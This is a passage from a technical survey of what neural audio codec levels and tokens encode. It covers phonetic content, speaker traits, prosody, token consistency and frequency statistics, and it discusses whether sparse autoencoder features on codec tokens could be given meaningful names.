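Mimi's teacher is WavLM, another self-supervised speech model. WavLM uses sound from before and after each moment. A codec for live conversation cannot wait for later sound, but distillation gives Mimi's level 1 some of the same information. According to *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, distillation made Mimi's first quantizer much better at distinguishing speech sounds but could make the decoded speech worse, so Mimi keeps level 1 separate from its seven-level RVQ.

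The size of this trade is easiest to see in X-Codec, because *Codec Does Matter* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares it with an otherwise identical codec trained without the speech model. X-Codec goes further than distillation by feeding HuBERT's output into the quantizer along with the encoder's, and using a second decoder to reconstruct HuBERT's output, so every level can carry speech content. At level 1, the ABX error for a single speaker was 26.4% without the speech model and 3.9% with it. With all eight levels, the speech model made X-Codec less faithful to the recording, with spectrograms about 15% further from the originals (0.62 compared with 0.54), but raised an automatic rating of naturalness from 3.72 to 4.01.

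Ye and colleagues measured the ABX error of several codecs, once from level 1 and once from all levels together:

| | One speaker, level 1 | One speaker, all levels | Two speakers, level 1 | Two speakers, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec (8 levels) | 21.5% | 17.5% | 28.3% | 27.0% |
| DAC (12 levels) | 26.3% | 21.7% | 32.7% | 33.2% |
| X-Codec's twin (8 levels) | 26.4% | 20.1% | 31.2% | 28.3% |
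| SpeechTokenizer (8 levels) | 3.5% | 3.6% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| X-Codec (8 levels) | 3.9% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 4.3% |

HuBERT scores 3.3% and 4.1%. The group treat the lack of improvement in SpeechTokenizer's later levels as a design limitation, but level 1 is already so close to HuBERT, its teacher, that little improvement was possible. The results for the first three codecs show that a reconstruction loss does little for phonetic discrimination at any level. In DAC, adding eleven more levels doesn't improve discrimination at all when the speakers differ.

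Level 1 of a distilled codec also carries most of the words. VALL-E, a text-to-speech model, generates level-1 tokens before the other levels. When Ye's group decoded only its level-1 tokens, a speech recognizer got 47% of the words wrong with EnCodec, 22% with the twin, 7.5% with SpeechTokenizer and 5.3% with X-Codec. These figures include VALL-E's own mistakes, and it probably makes more of them when the tokens are hard to predict from text.

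### What a level holds and what it adds

Studies of codebook levels measure two different things, and their results can look contradictory when they aren't. Let $q_i$ be the token at level $i$ and $Y$ some property of the speech, such as the speaker's identity. The mutual information $I(Y; q_i)$ is the number of bits that the token alone provides about the property. What level $i$ adds is the increase when a reader who already has the earlier tokens receives this one as well:

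$$I(Y; q_i \mid q_1, \dots, q_{i-1}) = I(Y; q_1, \dots, q_i) - I(Y; q_1, \dots, q_{i-1})$$

Suppose that each of two levels has tokens 1 and 2, all four pairs are equally common, and the speaker is asking a question exactly when the two tokens match. Neither token alone provides any information about whether the sentence is a question, but the two together determine it. Level 2 therefore holds no information about this on its own, but adds one bit to what level 1 provides. If level 2 instead always repeated level 1, and level 1 marked questions, level 2 would hold one bit on its own but add nothing to level 1.

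Both cases are relevant to real codecs. In an ordinary RVQ, a correction depends on the codeword it corrects, so testing level 5 alone may miss much of what it adds. Mimi's level 2 encodes the same vector as level 1, without first subtracting level 1's output, so the two can easily hold the same information.

Adding tokens never removes information, but it can worsen a score that depends on distances. Each added codeword shifts the codec vector, and the shift can reflect details other than the word, such as the speaker's timbre. Two recordings of the same word can therefore end up farther apart. This may be why DAC's score for two speakers worsens slightly, from 32.7% to 33.2%.

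### Content, voice and pitch in single levels

In *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025) examined what each level encodes on its own. They ran four codecs and a version of HuBERT on 5.4 hours of read English. This version of HuBERT assigns each moment of audio to one of 100 clusters, which roughly correspond to speech sounds. For each codec token, they counted how often each HuBERT cluster occurred at the same time. If a token always coincided with the same cluster, its best match would have a share of 100%.

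In BigCodec, which has a single level and no speech model as teacher, the best match had an average share of only 8%. DAC's level 1 matched HuBERT more consistently than its later levels, which suggests that even a reconstruction loss puts more of the speech content in the early levels. SpeechTokenizer's level 1 matched HuBERT closely, as it was trained to do, but its later levels also showed good matches, as did Mimi's. Sadok and colleagues take Mimi's later matches to mean that its split quantizer fails to confine linguistic content to level 1, and suggest that the long frames are responsible.

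Two other likely reasons are the repetition that parallel quantizers allow and chance matches in small samples. At 12.5 frames a second, 5.4 hours of speech gives each of Mimi's 2,048 tokens only about 120 occurrences per level, so some cluster will match a token more often than the others by chance. If all 100 clusters were equally common and a level held no content, the best match would still average around 4% in Mimi, but only about 2% in SpeechTokenizer, whose tokens each occur roughly 950 times. It is therefore safer to compare levels within one codec than to compare codecs.

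To look for speaker identity, the group averaged SpeechTokenizer's codewords over each of 720 recordings and plotted the averages in two dimensions. The 24 speakers barely separated at level 1, formed clear clusters at level 4, and formed looser but still visible clusters at level 8. Estimated mutual information peaked at the same levels as the clustering. Pitch was much harder to find. Tokens that coincided with one particular vowel showed no order by pitch when plotted, apart from a small group of high-pitched tokens at level 2. Pitch typically varied by about 40 Hz across occurrences of the same token.

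Yet the tokens do contain information about pitch. Sadok and colleagues trained a transformer to estimate pitch from whole sequences of SpeechTokenizer tokens, using all levels. Its average error was only about 40% larger than that of the same kind of network given a detailed spectrogram. For speech content, a transformer given BigCodec tokens identified the right HuBERT cluster 73.6% of the time, whereas guessing each token's best match would be right about 8% of the time. Both tests used the same tokens, and nearly all of the improvement came from reading them in sequence. This favors the learned-structure account, at least on where to look for speech sounds with an SAE in a codec without a teacher.

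### Speaker traits in the accumulated levels

Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, measured how information about speakers and their speech accumulates across codebook levels. They encoded speech with 17 codecs, decoded it from only the first $k$ levels, and ran trained classifiers on the result for seven traits: the speaker's sex, age group and accent, voice quality, emotion, speech flow (fluent or with various kinds of stutter), and non-verbal sounds such as laughter. Other researchers have also traced accent with SAEs. The score is how often a classifier makes the same decision as on the original recording, corrected for chance agreement. If a codec has $K$ levels and the score first comes within 10% of its final value at level $k$, the trait's depth is $(k-1)/(K-1)$. Depth ranges from 0, when level 1 is enough,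 to 1, when the classifier needs every level.

On average, sex needed the fewest levels, followed by speech flow. Emotion, accent and non-verbal sounds came next, and voice quality and age group needed the most. Differences within a trait could be as large as those between traits. Laughter was recoverable at a depth of about 20%, but sneezes and coughs only at 50 to 60%. The group suggest that early levels encode sounds with some voicing better than short bursts of noise. They also suggest that codecs capture common accents and emotions early because these dominate the training data. Their results for age conflict with this explanation, because adults between 30 and 60, probably the largest group in most training sets, needed slightly more levels than the young or the old.

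A speaker's sex and the texture of the voice become recoverable at quite different codebook depths, though both are properties of the voice. The ranking is therefore hard to reconcile with a simple progression from coarse to fine, in which the voice comes first and detail later.

Average depths for groups of codecs are less reliable, because depth is a fraction of the whole stack. A trait recoverable from the first four levels has a depth of 0.43 in a codec with eight levels and 0.10 in one with 32. Lee and colleagues found that distilled codecs preserve more of most traits at level 1 but have greater depths, and concluded that later levels still add a lot. But their nine distilled codecs average 13 levels and the other eight average 20, so some of the difference in depth may come from the number of levels alone. They warn that the groups differ in number of levels and in other ways.

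The classifiers may also misjudge sound decoded from one or two levels, which is often distorted. A classifier may change its decision because of the distortion even though the trait is still there, or keep its decision because of pitch when a listener would no longer recognize the voice. The study also used different recordings for different traits, with only 600 clips from 10 speakers for emotion. The rankings for sex and age are more reliable, since they come from the same recordings of nearly 1,300 speakers.

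### The meaning of "semantic"

Borsos and colleagues concluded from the surviving transcripts that their "semantic" tokens fully capture the semantic content. Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives*, object to the word "semantic". In linguistics, "big" and "large" are semantically similar, whereas "accept" and "except" are phonetically similar. A representation can preserve every word without placing words of similar meaning near each other. In English spelling, for example, the letters determine the word, but "big" and "large" share only a "g".

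Their main test uses pairs of spoken words cut from audiobooks. Some pairs are synonyms, taken from a dictionary of word senses, and others are near-homophones, whose phoneme sequences differ little. At each level, the group summed the codewords up to that point, measured the distance between the two words in a pair, and subtracted the distance between randomly paired words. If a codec encodes lexical meaning, synonyms should be closer together than random words. But from the early or middle levels on, synonyms in EnCodec and DAC were often no closer than random words. Near-homophones were closer than synonyms in all four codecs tested, including Mimi and MiMo-Audio-Tokenizer, whose training also involves transcribing speech with a language model.

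The group then measured how strongly codec vectors correlate with the width of the vocal tract, taken at 120 places between the lips and the larynx in real-time MRI recordings of people speaking. The correlation fell with each further level in EnCodec and DAC and rose in Mimi and MiMo. For Mimi, they also tested level 1 and the accumulated later levels separately. Level 1 was strongly phonetic, but the correlation still built up across the later levels with level 1 excluded. This agrees with the cluster counts of Sadok and colleagues, who used a different method, and makes it likely that Mimi's levels repeat information.

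The falling curves for EnCodec seem to conflict with the ABX errors, which improve from 21.5% to 17.5% as levels accumulate. This may be partly because Shi and colleagues compare words from many recordings, so speaker differences affect the distances, while that ABX score holds the speaker constant. When the ABX test uses two speakers, EnCodec's error improves by only 1.3 percentage points.

Their last test compares speech with text. Mimi and MiMo each belong to a system with a language model, which turns both text and speech tokens into vectors before processing them further. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether words that are close together in one set of vectors are also close together in the other. A score of 1 means the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and scale. Mimi scored 0.329 and MiMo 0.122. Any two sets of vectors would show some similarity, so the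 group also measured CKA after shuffling the pairing of spoken and written words. The real pairing scored only 0.087 higher than the shuffled one for Mimi and 0.054 higher for MiMo.

These results are good evidence that codec vectors are more phonetic than lexical. They are weaker evidence that the vectors contain no lexical meaning, because distances and CKA combine all dimensions, and meaning might occupy a few that contribute little. A linear probe could test for this. The CKA test also covers only representations before the language model, so it doesn't show what happens in later layers. In AudioLM, a transformer that reads only "semantic" tokens gave a higher probability to a real word such as "brick" than to an invented one such as "blick" in 71.5% of pairs, and to the grammatical sentence in 64.7% of sentence pairs, where chance is 50%. The tokens themselves need not contain that knowledge,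 since the transformer can learn words and grammar from the order of phonetic tokens, much as a text model could learn words from letters.

A phonetic token might be enough for the token-meaning account, which requires that a person can name what a token stands for, such as "the vowel in *bit*". But this changes the comparison with text, because the closest text equivalent of a "semantic" token is then a letter or a phonetic symbol. SAE features on text often respond to whole words and topics, and a codec token doesn't carry that kind of meaning.

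### Intonation in Mimi

If Mimi's level 1 were semantic in a broad sense, it should encode intonation, which in English can turn a statement into a question. Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether Mimi encodes it well. Both number the codebooks from zero, so their codebook 0 is level 1 here.

In *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026) made 1,029 versions of one recording of "He arrived on time", varying the pitch, length and pitch movement of the last syllable. They then tried to recover these values from the tokens of all eight levels with a nearest-neighbor method, which looks up the five most similar recordings. It recovered the exact length in 92.3% of cases, the exact pitch in 15.5% and the exact pitch movement in 8.1%. On a separate set of recordings from 630 speakers, they identified the correct speech sound from a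 frame's eight tokens in 68.3% of cases. They conclude that level 1 follows individual speech sounds (segments) and that the codec captures prosody less well.

Vigneaux and Cole (2026), in *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes*, used 4,656 recordings, nearly all of them by 30 speakers who imitated one of eight melodies on the last word of a sentence. They averaged each level's codewords over that word and trained a separate linear probe on each level to identify the melody. The best probes were right 31% of the time, more than twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common melody. Listeners reliably hear only five groups among the eight melodies, and the best probes identified the right group 45% of the time. For pairs of rising and falling melodies, accuracy was between 74% and 89%. Probes on levels 1, 2 and 3 all beat guessing, and level 2 beat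 level 1 on every task.

The results are compatible, since in the first study, too, the most useful tokens for predicting prosody were mainly from levels 2 to 4, with level 1 contributing to pitch. The large gap in accuracy comes mostly from the task. Ballier and colleagues predicted pitch as one of 40 values in steps of 10 Hz. Guessing would be right about 2.5% of the time, so 15.5% is well above chance. Their method also treats two tokens as simply different even when their codewords are almost the same. The linear probes of Vigneaux and Cole work on the codewords themselves, so they can use such similarities.

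The high figure for length deserves less weight. Ballier and colleagues point out that a longer syllable produces more tokens, so its length is easy to predict regardless of what the tokens encode. Their recordings also form a fine grid, so almost every test item had neighbors in the data that differed from it by only a small step.

Token counts from the same study show how information is split between levels more clearly than the accuracies do. Across the 1,029 versions, which keep the words constant while the prosody varies, level 1 used only 27 different tokens, level 2 used 163 and level 8 used 823. The researchers think 27 is about the number needed for variant pronunciations of the sounds in "time". Level 1 therefore changes little with the melody, but it still carries some information about it, since the probes on level 1 did not fail.

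AudioLM's claim that "semantic" tokens carry most of the prosody does not hold up for Mimi. Vigneaux and Cole suggest this is because developers had little cause to notice if a model such as WavLM neglected intonation. The standard benchmark for such models includes only one task that involves prosody, emotion recognition. But the choice of benchmark doesn't establish what WavLM learned, and AudioLM used a different speech model.

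In the recordings of 630 speakers, Ballier and colleagues also found that 31% of the level-2 tokens in use occurred only with men or only with women, compared with 9% at level 1 and 6 to 10% at levels 4 to 8. Much of what distinguishes male from female voices in Mimi therefore seems to be encoded in level 2, the first level of the acoustic RVQ. This is consistent with the shallow depth that Lee and colleagues found for sex. Ballier and colleagues also replaced all level-1 tokens of a recording with arbitrary numbers between 1 and 100, and the decoded speech sounded very similar to the original. They describe this only as a listening impression. If it holds up, the words must be available from levels 2 to 8, and an SAE feature that responds to a speech sound in Mimi could depend on any of several levels.

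### Music and other sounds

HuBERT and WavLM learn from speech, so distilling them into level 1 does nothing in particular for a piano or a dog. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a version of HuBERT on about 200,000 hours of general audio and built an X-Codec around it, again with a twin that lacked the extra model. They tested how well classifiers could recognize sounds and music from each codec's vectors:

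| | Everyday sounds (ESC-50) | Music genre (FMA) | Instruments (IRMAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 30.6 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| DAC | 27.7 | 38.5 | 30.3 |
| X-Codec's twin | 40.0 | 48.8 | 36.3 |
| General-audio HuBERT | 70.0 | 64.5 | 49.8 |
| X-Codec | 69.9 | 64.6 | 52.2 |

These scores describe whole codecs, not single levels. X-Codec matches its HuBERT, as expected, because its quantizer receives HuBERT's output. The group trained this HuBERT to predict EnCodec's level-1 tokens for hidden stretches of sound from the surrounding audio. It does about twice as well on everyday sounds as EnCodec's own vectors, which do poorly in the table. The tokens can't account for all of this improvement, because HuBERT takes sound directly as input and is much larger than a codec's encoder needs to be. Still, the model learned to represent recognizable content by predicting tokens that carry little of it,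 as we would expect from the learned-structure account.

Their music experiment does isolate level 1. They trained transformers to continue songs using only level-1 tokens, then compared the generated music with real music, both decoded from level 1. X-Codec's generated music was closer to the real music, with a distance score of 12.7 against 16.2 for the twin. This shows that X-Codec's level-1 tokens are easier for a transformer to continue convincingly, but not which of them, if any, stand for a chord or an instrument.

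Among non-verbal sounds, laughter, coughs and sneezes became recoverable at quite different depths. Borsos and colleagues proposed that in piano music, "semantic" tokens carry melody, harmony and rhythm, while acoustic tokens carry the sound of the instrument, but the measurements behind this division were all of speech. MusicGen, the most convenient transformer for an SAE experiment without text tokens, reads EnCodec tokens of music, so the speech results are only a rough guide to what its four levels encode.

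### Levels as a controlled comparison

In EnCodec, SpeechTokenizer and Mimi, every level has the same number of codewords. A level-8 token is therefore as discrete as a level-1 token, but in a distilled codec it usually carries much less speech content. This lets researchers vary content while holding discreteness fixed, which they can't do with text. They could train separate transformers on level-1 and late-level tokens, using the same sounds and the same SAE design. The discreteness account predicts similar results for both, while on the token-meaning account people should be able to name far more features for level 1. SpeechTokenizer suits this experiment better than Mimi, whose later levels hold much of the same content as its first. EnCodec could serve as a control because it isn't distilled, so any advantage for its level 1 would have to come from something else.

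Codebooks of the same size can still differ in how often their tokens repeat. When the words were held constant, Mimi's level 1 used 27 distinct tokens and level 8 used 823, so vectors at level 1 recur far more often in similar speech, and discreteness could explain any resulting advantage. In the recordings of 630 speakers, the difference nearly disappears, with 1,821 distinct tokens at level 1 and 1,943 at level 8. An experiment would need to match codebook size and how often tokens and short sequences of tokens recur.

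Comparing level 1 of X-Codec with level 1 of its twin would avoid some of these difficulties. The two levels have the same position in their stacks, and the codecs share their training data, training length and settings, but the ABX error is 3.9% for X-Codec and 26.4% for its twin.

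## What a single codec token stands for

The token-meaning account is about single tokens. An SAE feature that detects token 417 is only as easy to name as token 417 itself. But most of the measurements so far are of whole codebook levels, and a level's token sequences can carry a lot of speech content even if no token means anything alone, just as sequences of letters carry a book's content even though single letters usually mean nothing.

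### A test in two directions

A token has a meaning of its own if it always occurs with the same content, which a person can describe, and that content always gets the same token. People name a token detector by listening to clips where the token occurs, so they can't name it if those clips have no describable content in common. Even if they can name it, the name doesn't reliably predict the feature's activity when the same content can get different tokens. For example, if a codec uses six tokens for the sound "s", a detector for one of them misses most "s" sounds, and the description "s" is too broad.

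The conditional entropy $H(\text{content} \mid \text{token})$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about the content when the token is known, and $H(\text{token} \mid \text{content})$ is the uncertainty about the token when the content is known. Suppose a codec uses tokens 12 and 40 equally often for "s" and never for any other sound. Either token identifies the sound with certainty, so the first entropy is 0 bits for both tokens. Knowing that the sound is "s" still leaves two equally likely tokens, so the second entropy is 1 bit for that sound.

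Text tokens don't match content one-to-one either. "Bank" has at least two meanings, and a fragment such as "ing" has hardly any. "Big" and "large" have different tokens but nearly the same meaning, and many tokenizers also separate "Dog" from "dog". Text tokens match content consistently mainly when "content" means spelling, since a common word usually gets the same token wherever it appears. For a codec, the fair equivalent of spelling is a description of the sound.

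*STAB* (2024), a benchmark for speech tokenizers, tests the second direction in three ways. It compares the tokens for the same sentence spoken by two people, for the first four seconds of a recording encoded with and without the rest, and for the same sentence in English and German. Text tokens would fail the last comparison because "cat" and "Katze" are different strings.

### Identical sound, different tokens

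The easiest version of the second direction uses exactly the same samples twice. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*, cut slices of 0.2 seconds from 2,300 audiobook recordings. They encoded each slice alone and as part of its recording, then counted how often the two tokens for a frame agreed:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 8 |
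|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 74.7% | 61.2% | 41.3% | 17.9% |
| DAC | 63.4% | 46.2% | 32.8% | 30.9% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 41.5% | 23.1% | 11.6% | 5.3% |
| FunCodec | 29.3% | 10.1% | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| Liu's codec, trained for consistency | 96.1% | 91.1% | 79.6% | 57.2% |

According to the group, people can hardly hear the difference between the sounds decoded from the two sets of tokens.

This happens because an encoder uses sound from outside the frame it encodes. In the typical encoder that Liu and colleagues analyze, frames are 320 samples apart, but the convolutions compute each vector from 2,718 samples. At 16,000 samples a second, a 0.2-second slice has ten frames, and only about two of them depend entirely on sound inside the slice. This makes the test hard, although the group found the same pattern with slices of 0.3 and 0.4 seconds. The sounds around a vowel also differ from word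 to word in ordinary speech, so the same vowel can get different tokens.

Liu and colleagues suggest that early levels are more consistent because they carry speech content, which depends less on context than acoustic detail does. SpeechTokenizer is a problem for this explanation because its level 1 is far better than EnCodec's at telling speech sounds apart, yet its tokens change much more often. This may be because SpeechTokenizer's training target, HuBERT, uses a lot of context.

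RVQ would make agreement decline from level to level even if the levels didn't differ in content. When a level-1 token changes, level 2 receives a different residual, so its token will probably change too. If a changed token always changes all the later ones, EnCodec's figures imply that each level after the first keeps its token in 79 to 85% of the frames where the previous level kept its own, with no downward trend across levels. EnCodec's level 8 may therefore be no more fragile than level 2, except that it inherits changes from seven earlier levels. DAC doesn't fit this pattern, since its agreement stays at roughly a third from level 4 on.

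Inconsistency isn't an unavoidable cost of good sound. Liu and colleagues trained a codec with an additional loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{MSE}\big(v_t^{\text{slice}},\ v_t^{\text{phase}}\big)$$

Here $v_t^{\text{slice}}$ is the encoder's vector for frame $t$ when it receives only the slice. $v_t^{\text{phase}}$ is the vector for the same frame within the whole recording, after a slight, inaudible change of phase. MSE is the mean squared difference between the two. Agreement averaged over eight levels rose from 6.9% to 76.8%. The codec's ViSQOL score of 4.45 was close to FunCodec's 4.47 at the same bitrate.

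The tokens also became easier to generate. When the group trained VALL-E on them, its word error rate fell from 4.7% to 1.8%. But the phase change alone, without slicing, lowered it to 2.2% while agreement stayed at 7.0%, so consistency under slicing is only part of what makes tokens easier for a language model. *LLM-Codec* (2026) trains directly for predictability, using losses that favor tokens a model can predict several steps ahead and that align audio with text inside a frozen language model. Predictable tokens needn't be nameable either, since the tokens for a long hum are easy to predict whatever they stand for.

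### The same content in another voice

A stricter version of the second direction is that the tokens should stay the same when another person says the same thing. *Content is What Remains* (2026) describes a tokenizer trained on different recordings of the same content. The average edit distance between the token sequences of two such recordings was 0.06, or about six insertions, deletions or replacements per hundred tokens. A classifier identified speakers with 93% accuracy from HuBERT's vectors, but with only 1.2% accuracy when this tokenizer was used. *BEST-STD2.0* (2025), a tokenizer for finding spoken terms in recordings, used 5,000 pairs of the same term from different speakers. Its tokens overlapped more than those of every other tokenizer tested. The other tokenizers' overlap also fell sharply in noise and strong reverberation.

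Both tokenizers do well because they discard information about the voice, which a codec has to keep. When two people say the same word, their codec tokens must differ somewhere so that the codec can rebuild both recordings. The same conflict exists in music. The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) points out that similar passages can have many acoustic realizations. Preserving every detail makes the next token harder to predict, but compressing too much limits sound quality.

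Noise makes the conflict more obvious. Park, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*, added noise as loud as the speech to recordings and encoded them with 13 codecs and speech tokenizers. The average edit distance from the clean tokens was between 0.66 and 1.00, depending on the codec, the recordings and the noise. This would be a drastic failure for a transcript, but some of the change is correct for reconstruction because the noise is now part of the sound.

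RVQ could avoid the conflict by keeping level 1 the same across voices while later levels differ. Volhejn tested something close to this with Mimi. He kept the level-1 tokens of a recording and had a language model choose all the others. The voice changed completely, but the words stayed the same. So a sequence of level-1 tokens can determine the words, but the test doesn't show whether each token stands for anything by itself.

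### Mimi's level 1 and the variants of a speech sound

The best case for a meaningful codec token comes from Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*. They asked whether Mimi's level-1 tokens stand for phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words, or for allophones, the forms a phoneme takes in different contexts. For example, English speakers pronounce the "t" in "top" with a puff of air but the "t" in "stop" without one, and these two sounds are allophones of the same phoneme.

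The study used TIMIT, a collection in which 630 Americans read the same two sentences, "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" and "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that". To make speakers easier to compare, the study kept only recordings with the most common number of frames, which was 42 for the first sentence (58 speakers) and 35 for the second (55 speakers). An automatic aligner located the phonemes, and each token got the label of the phoneme that took up most of its 80 milliseconds.

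| | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| $H(\text{phoneme} \mid \text{token})$ | 0.31 bits | 0.33 bits |
| $H(\text{token} \mid \text{phoneme})$ | 2.58 bits | 2.63 bits |

Tokens predict phonemes very well. On average, a token's most common phoneme accounted for 89% of its occurrences. With about 25 phonemes in the data, a token that carried no information about the phoneme could leave up to 4.6 bits of uncertainty. Phonemes predict tokens much less well. A phoneme's most common token covered only about 39% of its occurrences, and the remaining uncertainty about the token, 2.6 bits, is the same as for a choice among six equally common tokens.

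The choice among those tokens depends strongly on context. For 15 phonemes that occurred in both sentences, Saloev and colleagues compared the tokens used in each sentence, using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and 0.693 for distributions with nothing in common. The average was 0.61, compared with 0.14 when they shuffled occurrences between the sentences. For "g" and "s" it was 0.693, so the "g" in "greasy" and the "g" in "rag" had practically no tokens in common. The codec used 5 different tokens for the vowel of "had" in the first sentence, where only one word contains it, and 35 in the second, where several words do, including "rag" and "that".

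Saloev and colleagues conclude that level 1 encodes allophones. This is plausible, but they couldn't check it directly because their phoneme labels come from a pronouncing dictionary that doesn't mark most allophones. The length of Mimi's frames could explain part of the result more simply. The average phoneme in the first sentence lasted 82 milliseconds, about as long as a frame, but phoneme and frame boundaries rarely coincide, so a frame labeled "g" often contains part of a neighboring sound. Its token might stand for "gr" or "ag" rather than a variety of "g".

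Using only two sentences may also make the tokens look more phonetic than they are. A token that marked nothing except the end of a sentence would match the "r" of "year" perfectly in the first one. The group's summary score, phone-normalized mutual information (PNMI), has the same weakness:

$$\text{PNMI} = \frac{I(\text{token};\ \text{phoneme})}{H(\text{phoneme})}$$

The score is the share of the uncertainty about the phoneme that the token removes. Mimi's level 1 scored 0.84 on both sentences, compared with 0.22 and 0.29 for shuffled tokens. Shuffling corrects for the small sample, but it also destroys any link between a token and a place in the sentence, so we can't tell whether such links raised the score. Zhang and colleagues reported 0.71 for SpeechTokenizer's level 1 and 0.28 for EnCodec's, measured on the full TIMIT training set. Mimi's lead over SpeechTokenizer could disappear on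 material as varied as TIMIT, though its lead over EnCodec is much larger.

The scores for Mimi's later levels, between 0.56 and 0.67, are harder to interpret. If every token occurred only once, PNMI would be 1 whatever the tokens encoded. Later levels spread similar speech over many more tokens than level 1 does, so they would probably score higher by chance, but Saloev and colleagues give a shuffled baseline only for level 1.

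They also changed tokens and measured how many words a speech recognizer got wrong. Replacing one level-1 token didn't change the error rate. Replacing all of them with a single constant raised it from 49% to 70%, so level 1 matters for recognizing words, but the recognizer still gets some right without it. The test used eight sentences from one speaker, and the baseline was poor because Mimi's reconstruction with unchanged tokens raised the error rate from 19% to 49%.

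### Word-like frequencies without word-like meaning

Codec tokens can also be compared with words by how often each one occurs. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the $r$-th most common word in natural language is roughly proportional to $1/r^s$, with $s$ close to 1. The second most common word is about half as frequent as the first, and the tenth about a tenth as frequent.

*Analysis of Semantic and Acoustic Token Variability* (Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues, 2025) counted tokens in 960 hours each of speech, music and other sounds. Single level-1 tokens of EnCodec and DAC did not follow such a law, but sequences of four or more did in all three kinds of audio. *Analysing the Language of Neural Audio Codecs* (Park, Takamichi and colleagues, 2025) found that sequences of three tokens came closest to the statistics of words in English and Mandarin. Single codec tokens occur much more evenly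 than words do. In the later study by Park and colleagues, Mimi's level-1 tokens were about as unpredictable as an even choice among 1,232 of the 2,048 possible tokens.

The later study's results also seem to favor distilled codecs. Converted to the exponent $s$, they are 1.03 for sequences of two Mimi tokens and 0.99 for sequences of three SpeechTokenizer tokens, but only 0.67 for EnCodec and 0.58 for DAC. But the exponent depends on sequence length, and Mimi's tokens fit a power law best in sequences of four. Park and colleagues use "language-like" only to describe the shape of the statistics, and they point out that city populations and image codec tokens have similar distributions.

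A keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar shows how little meaning such a curve requires. If somebody presses the 27 keys at random, any particular word of $L$ letters has a frequency proportional to $27^{-L}$. There are $26^L$ words of that length, so its rank is roughly $26^L$. Frequency therefore falls with rank approximately as

$$f(r) \propto r^{-\ln 27 / \ln 26} \approx r^{-1.01}$$

Ashihara and colleagues measured a Zipf exponent of 0.98 for the words in a set of audiobook transcripts. The random text fits Zipf's law about as well by this measure, although its words mean nothing. Frequency counts also stay the same if we swap the tokens' contents, so we can't use them to tell what any token stands for.

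Listening to the common sequences is more informative. Ashihara and colleagues found that they were mostly silence between stretches of talking in speech, basic drum sounds in music, and low-frequency hum in other recordings. These are all easy to name, so even a codec trained only for reconstruction has some tokens with describable content. But DAC used several tokens for similar silence, among them 200, 297, 730 and 1022, so even silence fails the second direction of the test.

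The group also measured how much the preceding tokens help to predict the next one. In a DAC with 32 levels, they helped at levels 1 to 5, equally for speech, music and other sounds, but hardly at all at later levels. In codecs trained on all three kinds of audio, level-1 tokens occurred at different rates in each kind, while later levels used nearly the same tokens in all three. Level-1 tokens therefore give some evidence of whether a recording is speech or music, but tokens from late levels give almost none.

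### From nameable tokens to corrections

No codec token matches a common written word in both directions, but some come much closer than others:

| | Does the token identify the content? | Does the content identify the token? |
|---|---|---|
| **Common word in text** | Usually, apart from ambiguous words | Yes for spelling, no for meaning |
| **Level 1 of a distilled codec** | Usually one speech sound in certain surroundings | No, several tokens per speech sound |
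| **Level 1 of a reconstruction-only codec** | Sometimes, as with silence or a drum; only loosely for speech | No, even silence has several tokens |
| **Later level of an ordinary RVQ** | Not without the earlier tokens | No, it tends to change when an earlier token does |

A good name for one of Mimi's level-1 tokens might be "g before r". Someone who knows phonetics could probably work out such a name from enough clips, but most listeners would need the surrounding word to recognize the sound, because the token lasts only 80 milliseconds. An SAE trained on these tokens could merge the six or so tokens of a phoneme into one feature, which would have a simpler name and do more than detect a single token.

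BigCodec's single codebook avoids corrections, but its tokens match speech sounds only loosely, so avoiding corrections isn't enough to make tokens nameable. In an ordinary RVQ, most tokens after level 1 can't be described without the earlier ones. With 1,024 codewords per level, a level-5 token can follow $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, combinations of earlier tokens. Training for consistency doesn't change this, because the tokens still encode corrections even if those corrections recur reliably. Mimi's level 2 is a partial exception, because it doesn't correct level 1 and many of its tokens occurred only with speakers of one sex. A listener could name such a token "male voice", but the same name would apply to hundreds of tokens.

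## What discreteness alone gives a sparse autoencoder

An SAE could score well on codec vectors even if the tokens meant nothing, because a codec vector, like an SAE's reconstruction, is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list.

### A codec vector is already a sparse code

Suppose we put the codewords from every level side by side as the columns of one matrix $C$. For EnCodec at 6 kbps, $C$ has 128 rows and 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 columns. Let $b$ be a list of 8,192 entries in eight blocks, one for each level. Each block has a 1 at the chosen token and zeros everywhere else. The codec vector is then

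$$\hat{v} = Cb$$

An SAE's decoder has the same form, $\hat{x} = Dz + c$. For the codec, the codewords are the dictionary $D$, $b$ holds the feature activations $z$, and the offset $c$ is zero. Only 8 of the 8,192 entries in $b$ are active, or about 0.1%. Many SAEs restrict their directions to length one, but this makes no real difference because each codeword's length can be moved into its entry in $b$.

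A text embedding fits the same equation with a single block, where $C$ is the embedding table and $b$ has one active entry across the whole vocabulary.

An SAE that learned the codewords and always detected them correctly would rebuild every codec vector perfectly with eight active features. One of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B explained 85% of the variance with 160 active features. But every feature of the codec SAE would be a token detector, such as one that is active exactly when the level-5 token is 417, and most of those tokens encode corrections that nobody can name. The equation would also hold for codebooks of random numbers and randomly chosen tokens.

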